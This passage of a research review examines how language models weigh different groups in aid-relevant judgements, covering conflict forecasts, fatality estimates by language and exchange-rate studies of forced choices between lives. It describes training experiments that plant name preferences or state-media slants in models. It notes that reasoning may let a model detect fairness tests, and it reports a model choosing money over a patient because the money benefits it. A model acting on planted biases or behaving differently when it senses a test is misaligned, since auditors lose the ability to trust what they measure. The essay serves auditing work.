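Another approach keeps the same groups but gives more precise evidence about them. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) compared how models judged students from different backgrounds when prompts gave vague descriptions and when they gave concrete metrics. With concrete metrics, the average bias fell from 0.19 to 0.07 on the study's scale, from 0.31 to 0.08 for socioeconomic groups, and from 0.15 to 0.06 for racial groups. This fits the idea that models use stereotypes to fill in missing facts. Guey and colleagues' finding that gaps in police dispatch were largest when the danger was unclear fits this idea too.

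A mistaken belief alone doesn't explain one of the results well. After vague but positive descriptions, models blamed immigrant students for a lack of effort more than they blamed comparison students (a difference of −0.25). After neutral metrics, they judged immigrant students more sympathetically than comparison students (+0.30). If the gap came only from a mistaken belief, better evidence should have brought it to about zero. The metrics may have prompted a different judgment, perhaps that these students had achieved the same results in harder circumstances. An auditor who reported only the size of the gap would see almost no change and miss the reversal.

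### Changing the training text

To test whether mention frequency caused a gap, researchers have to change the training text, because the prompt can't show this. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* changed it by evening out how often countries appeared.

For *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), researchers invented 50 pairs of people, along with institutions, awards and journals to associate with them, and continued training existing models on text about them. They varied how much more often one person in each pair appeared with the relevant keywords, restarting from the same saved model each time. They then measured which of the two names the model preferred as an answer. The preference increased with exposure in all nine combinations of model and random seed. Since only the exposure differed between the runs, the result is good evidence that exposure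 caused the change. The study doesn't show how large the effect is in ordinary pretraining, where the text about two people differs in many other ways.

Repetition made much less difference in a simulation from *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, in which a small model kept learning from a stream of news reports. The model absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people when it trained on every copy of each claim and 83% when it trained on each claim once, a difference small enough to be chance. The two findings are compatible because one mention can be enough to teach a model a claim, while extra mentions still make the model more likely to give one name instead of a competing one.

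In the simulation, copies did most of their damage earlier, when a second model judged which claims to train on. As the judge, phi4 accepted 57% of all lies when it was given every report, but only 33% when it was given one report from each group of detected copies. It still accepted almost as many true claims. A developer could use the same method to choose which reports of a disaster to train on.

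None of these experiments involves a disaster. A direct test would add two invented floods to the training text, with identical surveys reporting 1,000 deaths each, and reprint only the survey of flood A. If the trained model then gave flood A more money, the reprints would be the cause. Asking the model for both death tolls would help show whether the reprints had raised its estimate for flood A or changed only how it divides the money.

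### Forecasts of violence in 22 countries

*The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026), the most relevant test on real conflicts, compares forecasts with and without added evidence. It tests whether language models predict violence less well in countries that get little news coverage.

Nemkova measured coverage as the number of English-language news articles per conflict event from January 2020 to February 2026. The articles came from GDELT, a database that indexes news from thousands of outlets, and the events from ACLED, which records political violence and protests. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, a 224-fold gap when calculated from the unrounded figures. Ukraine had 1.1 million articles, the most of any country, but only 4.2 per event, because it also had the most events.

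Nemkova called countries under-covered if they had at most two articles per event and over-covered if they had more than ten. The under-covered countries were Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Myanmar, Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen. Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland were over-covered.

Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o predicted whether deaths in the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. In one condition, they received only the country's name and the dates. In another, they also received the number of ACLED events in each of three earlier months. Deaths escalated in 132 of the 660 test cases.

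For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on earlier cases from the same countries. It used eleven features of recent violence, such as total deaths and whether deaths were rising, but not the country's name.

The study scores the forecasts with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted escalations that happened) and recall (the share of actual escalations that the model predicted). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1.

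| Forecaster | Under-covered | Middle | Over-covered | All countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts escalation | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, name and dates only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| Llama with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, name and dates only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

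Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from under-covered countries, so its score there is the same as that of a rule that always predicts escalation. GPT-4o never predicted escalation in the 120 cases from over-covered countries and missed all five escalations that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

Sparse coverage therefore did not lead to less alarm. The precision and recall figures let us calculate how often each model predicted escalation.

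| Coverage | Deaths escalated | Llama, name and dates only | Llama with event counts | GPT-4o, name and dates only | GPT-4o with event counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-covered | 25% | 100% | 33% | 69% | 20% |
| Middle | 22% | 64% | 29% | 39% | 25% |
| Over-covered | 4% | 29% | 29% | 0% | 23% |

When given no evidence, both models predicted escalation most often in the countries with the least coverage. If a relief office had sent money whenever Llama predicted escalation, these countries would have received the most per case. But constant predictions of escalation are useless for deciding which month to act in, so the people there would still have been badly served.

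With the event counts, the large differences between the groups of countries almost disappeared, but the forecasts for under-covered countries became worse. GPT-4o predicted 32 of the 53 actual escalations there from the name and dates alone, but only eight with the extra evidence. An auditor who measured only the gap in alarm would mistake this for a success, so an information test needs to check whether the answers improve as well as whether the gap closes.

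Nemkova concludes that the models can't interpret the evidence properly, which would be an evidence-use failure. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the models received counts of events while the correct answer depended on deaths, and a month with many protests can have few deaths. The counts also ended before the period that the logistic regression used. The regression had figures for deaths and was trained on 968 earlier cases, while the language models had no examples. Its results show that recent violence contains a useful signal, but we can't tell whether the language models would have used that signal if they had received it. Both language models are also much older than the best models of late 2026.

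*Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) found something similar with the even older GPT-4, which had to choose among four trends in five countries. Retrieved evidence lowered its accuracy in four countries and didn't raise it in the fifth. On another measure, which gives each trend equal weight, the evidence raised its score in three countries and lowered it in one.

The link with coverage is also weak. Over-covered countries had only five escalations, so one or two different answers would change those scores a lot. Nemkova had no access to either model's training data and used English news as a stand-in. The results for individual countries suggest that Llama's predictions instead followed each country's reputation for violence, which is only loosely related to how much news each event gets. Llama predicted escalation in all 30 cases from Israel, the most heavily covered country,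 and in every case from Ukraine, Haiti and Sudan. It never predicted escalation in Lebanon, where deaths escalated eight times.

### Airstrike tolls in four languages

In an older study, *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) compared answers about the same victims in different languages. They took 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from the UCDP database and asked GPT-3.5 how many people each strike had killed, repeating the question 50 times in each language.

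The death tolls were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish, with uncertainties of 11 and 12 percentage points. These percentages are relative to the average of the two tolls, so a 34% gap would mean, for example, 83 deaths in Hebrew and 117 in Arabic. In the preprint, Kazenwadel and Steinert (2023) had reported a gap of 27%, based on ten airstrikes per conflict. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to deny a strike or describe another event when asked in the attacker's language. Counting those answers as zero deaths would raise the average gap to over 50%. A small check with GPT-4 showed the same pattern.

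Steinert and Kazenwadel searched Arabic news for reports of the Israeli strikes, and the death tolls they found agreed with UCDP's. GPT-3.5's tolls were too high in both languages, so the lower Hebrew figures were more accurate than the Arabic ones. The researchers think the model attached tolls from better-known attacks to the strikes in the questions. Such attacks usually kill more people, and which ones are well known depends on the language. When asked in Turkish about Turkish strikes, the model often described 13 Turkish captives whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave. The researchers found a death toll in Turkish news for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, so the model may have had little other information to use.

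The study shows a difference in the model's estimates, not in its concern for the victims. The researchers asked the model only how many people had died, not to rate the victims' urgency or divide any money. The victims of each strike were the same in both languages. If a relief office used these estimates to allocate aid, it would give the victims less after asking in Hebrew, even if it counted every death equally.

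The researchers also asked more generally what had happened in each Israeli strike, and the Arabic answers mentioned dead children six times as often as the Hebrew ones. This unequal attention may simply reflect what the texts in each language describe. To test for unequal concern, an auditor would give the model the same verified toll and details of the victims in both languages and ask how urgently the survivors need help.

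Newer studies measure other things but still find that models' answers depend on the language of the question. *High-Risk Memories?* (2026) found this for the accuracy of several early chatbots on Second World War atrocities in Ukraine. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. The difference in agreement could range from −100 (entirely pro-Ukrainian) to 100 (entirely pro-Russian). It averaged −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, so the models leaned towards Ukraine even in Russian. Many of the statements mix facts with values, for example on whether Russia was justified in using force, so these scores can't separate beliefs from moral weights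 either.

Chupilkin suggests that propaganda in the training text may explain part of the pattern but doesn't trace it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, tested a similar explanation for China. In training datasets, they found text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated, and they trained an open-weight model further on such material. They report that its answers about China's political institutions and leaders became more positive. Researchers could test the airstrike explanation in the same way, by training one copy of a model on Hebrew reports of the strikes and another on Arabic reports, then asking both in English for the tolls.

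## Forced choices between lives: do they measure concern?

The best-known evidence that language models value groups unequally comes from making them choose between lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between outcomes such as saving some number of people from one country or from another, then converted the answers into "exchange rates". They calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life. If that figure means what it appears to, it measures moral weight directly, which other audits have struggled to do.

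### How choices become an exchange rate

In each prompt, the researchers describe two outcomes, ask "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and allow only "A" or "B" as an answer. They ask each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, and record how often the language model picks each outcome.

The answers vary, so the researchers fit a random-utility model to them. This is a statistical model in which every outcome has a score that fluctuates from one choice to the next, following a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ². The language model picks outcome x over outcome y whenever x's score happens to be higher, which has the probability:

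P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

The function Φ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of one unit gives 84% if the two variances add up to 1. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted probabilities match the recorded choices.

The outcomes include different numbers of people from each country, so the researchers can fit a curve to each country's scores:

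score for saving N people = a × ln(N) + b

The slope a measures how much the number of people matters, and b how much the choices favour that country. The researchers drop any group whose scores don't fit the curve well. The exchange rate is the ratio of the two numbers of people at which two countries' scores are equal. If both countries have the same slope, it is:

exchange rate = e^((b₁ − b₂) / a)

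Because the exchange rate is calculated by dividing by the slope, the same preference at equal numbers can produce different exchange rates. Suppose the variances always add up to 1, and saving people from Japan scores 0.5 higher than saving the same number from the United States. The model then picks Japan 69% of the time when the numbers are equal. The table uses these invented figures to show the exchange rate at different slopes.

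| Slope | How often the model saves ten people over one person from the same country | American lives per Japanese life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 12 |

All three models favour Japan to the same degree when the number of lives on each side is equal. A rate of 12 can therefore come from a modest preference for Japan in a model that barely responds to how many people it saves.

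The models' choices in the study followed a consistent pattern. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers the first outcome to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. GPT-4o's scores also stayed similar when the researchers translated the prompts into six other languages, reworded the question or relabelled the options. The method therefore measures something stable, at least under these changes, but stable choices can have many causes besides concern.

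### Americans came last

The first version of the paper by Mazeika and colleagues ranks 11 countries by how much GPT-4o's choices favoured their people. From most to least favoured, they were Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Among religious groups, the model would trade roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

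English text covers the United States very heavily, so Americans should have ranked near the top if frequent mention raised a group's moral weight. Instead, the order runs roughly from the poorest country to the richest. Post-training might have caused this, as it seems to have caused the preference for Black job applicants in some models. Alternatively, the model might associate a rescue in a poor country with greater need.

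Another large audit found nearly the opposite order. In *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham gave 20.3 million forced choices between places to GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper version of the same model. Their 311 questions included which place has more beautiful people, smarter people or better bread. According to the University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), the model systematically favoured wealthier, Western regions. The CADE Project's *Oxford Internet Institute study finds ChatGPT reinforces global inequalities* lists the United States among the places that tended to rank higher and reports that poorer regions, particularly in Africa, often came last.

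The choice of model probably doesn't explain the reversal, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini differed by less than 3% in a pilot test by Kerche and colleagues. But the questions were very different. The silicon gaze audit measures a place's reputation, and someone can think poorly of a country's bread without caring any less when its people die. A good reputation in the training text evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will favour a country's people when choosing between lives.

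### Which news is better?

A critic reran part of the exchange-rate experiment with the released code and questioned how models might interpret the prompt. The prompt describes the two options as "observations about the state of the world", so a model could treat them as news and pick the better news.

News that someone in Nigeria has survived malaria is plainly good. News that someone in the United States has survived it is more mixed, because few people catch malaria there and the case could be a sign of an outbreak. A person who valued both lives equally could still prefer the news from Nigeria. The method would record this preference as a higher value for Nigerian lives, even though it would come from beliefs about what each case implies.

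The critic tested this idea by stating who would die under each option. In the original wording, a model might choose between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims. The new wording adds that the Muslims die if the Christians are saved, and that the Christians die if the Muslims are saved. With this change, the gaps for GPT-4o shrank sharply.

| Exchange rate | Original wording | Cost stated |
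|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| American lives per Nigerian life | 12 | 2.0 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |

The rates for Nigeria follow from the critic's figures for each country relative to Japan. The order of these groups stayed the same, but the critic doubted that noisy data could distinguish a rate of 1.4 from equality. Even with the original wording, the critic's rate for Americans was well below the paper's figure of ten.

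One odd answer from GPT-4o-mini also suggested that it was comparing pieces of news. Offered a choice between receiving $30 and saving a Muslim patient's life, the model had a 68% chance of taking the money, and explained that the money would benefit it directly. The prompt already said that the patient would otherwise die, but when the critic also listed the death under the money option, the model almost always chose to save the patient. Mantas Mazeika, the paper's lead author, could not reproduce the choice of the money and pointed out that sums of money were near the bottom of the full ranking.

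Mazeika replied that the prompts were meant to compare the states of the world implied by each piece of news. On this view, stating the cost changes the states being compared, so we should expect different scores. The critic objected that the paper still reports the results as the value of lives in each country, which most readers will take to mean the value of the lives themselves. That objection seems right, and the difference matters because an exchange rate between people is much more alarming than one between pieces of news.

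Mazeika also argued that the malaria example doesn't apply, because the experiment specified only a "terminal illness" and people die of those everywhere. The researchers had tried adding that the patients "would otherwise die", in case each country's quality of health care was affecting the answers, and the rates changed little. Mazeika thinks this wording also makes clear that only one group survives. The critic asked why, in that case, stating the deaths explicitly had made such a difference.

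The two rewordings rule out different beliefs. Stating that patients would otherwise die rules out the belief that American hospitals would have saved them anyway. Only the critic's version specifies what happens to the people in the other option.

But the critic's result doesn't prove that beliefs caused the original gap. Stating both death tolls could also make the model more responsive to the numbers by drawing attention to them. By the formula above, a model about three and a half times as responsive would show the whole fall from 6.2 to 1.7, even if it leaned towards Japan just as much at equal numbers. Comparing the raw choices at equal numbers under both wordings would help separate these explanations.

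Mazeika's most important reply was that exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering. Mazeika compared this to the difference between quick and considered judgments in people, and agreed that the models have no single set of values for every situation. The reasoned answers are more relevant to a relief office, since it can let a model reason before ranking appeals. But reasoning may also make a model more likely to detect that it is being tested for fairness, so rates near 1 in a questionnaire don't guarantee equal treatment in an aid ranking.

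When another writer later reran the method, Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured "undocumented immigrants" above every other immigration group in the test but ranked "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. These terms largely describe the same people, so the choices must depend partly on the connotations of the words, which is a further reason for caution.

### When the model may say "no preference"

The original prompts had no option for rating two outcomes equally good. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether this mattered by giving GPT-4o all 55 pairs of the same 11 countries, in both orders. They used a four-point scale, on which the model had to lean towards one country, and a five-point scale that added "No preference".

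GPT-4o chose "No preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale, so all 11 countries received the same score. On the four-point scale, it again ranked some countries above others. Khan and colleagues conclude that such rankings result largely from how researchers ask the question.

A forced choice can produce a ranking even when there is no difference in concern. For example, a nurse might consider two patients equally urgent but have only one bed. If the nurse always breaks such ties alphabetically by surname, the choices will be consistent, and scores fitted to them will wrongly suggest that the nurse cares more about patients called Adams than patients called Young.

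Models have habits like this too. If a model always picks option A, asking the question in both orders splits its answers evenly between the two outcomes, which Mazeika interprets as indifference. This corrects for a habit that depends on an option's position, but not for one that depends on the country's name.

However, tie-breaking can't explain an exchange rate of ten, because a model that valued lives equally and broke ties in Japan's favour would still save two Americans over one Japanese person. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings on a scale and did not calculate exchange rates, so their result doesn't show how GPT-4o would answer when more lives are at stake on one side. A better test would let the model choose between saving one Japanese person, saving five Americans, and "No preference". A model that values lives equally should save the five, and answering "No preference" would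 suggest that it was avoiding the question.

A neutral answer is also not necessarily more honest than a forced choice. Developers train models not to discriminate, and Mazeika and colleagues expected that GPT-4o might deny preferring one country's people if asked outright. Which format is more informative depends on the intended use. If a relief office's software allows tied rankings, the auditor should allow ties too.

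### The same choice in an essay or a Reddit post

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make the same choices when the question comes up during another task. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models, made over 1.2 million choices. In some prompts the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and in others they had no task. The models could reason briefly before choosing.

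One experiment compared 50 outcomes, including preventing one death in each of seven world regions. The overall order was very similar across tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. This is a weak test of consistency, because the list ranges from curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war, which any sensible ranking will put far apart. The order of the outcomes about human life was much less stable. Between the two tasks that differed most, the rank correlation for these outcomes averaged 0.71 across the models and fell to 0.42 for Qwen, a Chinese model.

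Exchange rates also varied across the five settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate was 2.47 times the smallest. By model, this median ratio ranged from 1.69 for the smallest Llama model to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These rates are not comparable with the ten American lives per Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues divide one outcome's score by another's, whereas the original study calculated how many people it would take to make two scores equal. Their median also includes pairs that don't involve human lives, such as elephants and money, and a ratio of scores can change sharply when one score is close to zero. The more relevant rate, between money and human life, varied by a median factor of 1.89.

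The setting could also change which outcomes a model ranked above a human life. For six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other settings.

In a second experiment, the researchers repeated part of the silicon gaze audit with 15 countries and six questions. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of the tests, while paraphrasing the prompt did so in 10%. This may explain why the original exchange rates looked robust, since the checks on them mostly varied the wording and not the task.

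On subjective questions, such as which country has better vibes, Claude and the French and Chinese models favoured the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Compared with its own average, each of the five models favoured richer countries more when it had no task and poorer countries more when writing a video script. An audit that only asks questions without a task will therefore tend to find more favour for rich countries than one that covers several tasks. The researchers didn't retest GPT-4o-mini, so its results in the original audit might still hold across tasks.

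Trhlik and colleagues leave open what changes between tasks. A model might weigh the outcomes differently, or it might predict that a teacher and a Reddit user want different answers. In either case, a relief office should test the model on the aid task itself.

### Do the rankings matter outside the questionnaire?

Newer models still produce consistent rankings when forced to choose, but the questions don't always concern harm. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* ranks people, companies and countries by the choices of models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. For countries, it asks which of two the model trusts more to be a force for good, and which it would rather see gain influence. Neither question mentions lives or suffering. A model could distrust a government and still put its people first for aid, perhaps because the government treats them badly.

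The dashboard does include the question "Who do you care about more?", but only for prominent individuals. Its scores use the Elo scale from chess, on which a gap of 400 points means that a model would pick the higher-ranked person ten times as often as the other, not that it would trade ten lives for one. The dashboard also excludes refusals, so if a model usually declines to compare people, its ranking of them reflects only the comparisons it does make.

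Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether such preferences affect how well models work. They asked seven models to choose between policies, and between saving lives grouped by nationality, religion and animal species. Rankings fitted to some of these choices correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people of a certain nationality. Each model wrote one version for an outcome it had ranked highly and another for one it had ranked low. A panel of AI judges compared the two without knowing which was which.

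The judges preferred the version written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When a prompt urged the model to make a strong effort, the judges preferred the resulting version 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognise it.

This is good evidence against treating the rankings as goals the models work towards. It is less reassuring for aid decisions, where the choice itself does the harm, however much effort the model puts into its prose. Zhou and Ackerman describe earlier research by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice did follow their measured preferences. A relief office asking a model where to send money is much closer to that case than to the writing competition.

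### What a forced choice can establish

A forced choice can show that a group's name changes what a model picks under a particular prompt. The direction of this effect is fairly well established for GPT-4o in bare questions about lives, where it favored Japanese people and Nigerians over Americans with both the original wording and the critic's. The size of the gap is not well established, and neither is its cause, because a choice between lives, like a split of relief money, depends on both the model's beliefs and the moral weight it gives each group.

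An auditor could learn more by specifying the facts. The prompt would say that both groups have the same illness, ages and chance of recovery, and that everyone the model doesn't choose will die. The auditor would then vary the number of people in each group and offer "No preference" as an answer. The table shows a proposed design, not results, and lists the answers that different models should give.

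| What the model does | 100 Japanese or 100 Americans | 100 Japanese or 200 Americans | 100 Japanese or 400 Americans | 100 Japanese or 400 Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every life equally | No preference | 200 Americans | 400 Americans | 400 Japanese |
| Counts one Japanese life as three American lives | 100 Japanese | 100 Japanese | 400 Americans | 400 Japanese |
| Favours Japan and ignores the numbers | 100 Japanese | 100 Japanese | 100 Japanese | No preference |

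A model that counts lives equally but breaks ties in Japan's favour would match the top row unless the auditor removed the neutral option. A model that chooses the Japanese group regardless of how many lives are on each side is also unfair to Americans, but no exchange rate describes it, because no number of Americans would change its choice.

If a model's answers matched the middle row and the model accepted the stated facts, unequal moral weight would be the likely explanation. The auditor could check whether the model accepted the facts by asking it how many people in each group would survive under each option.
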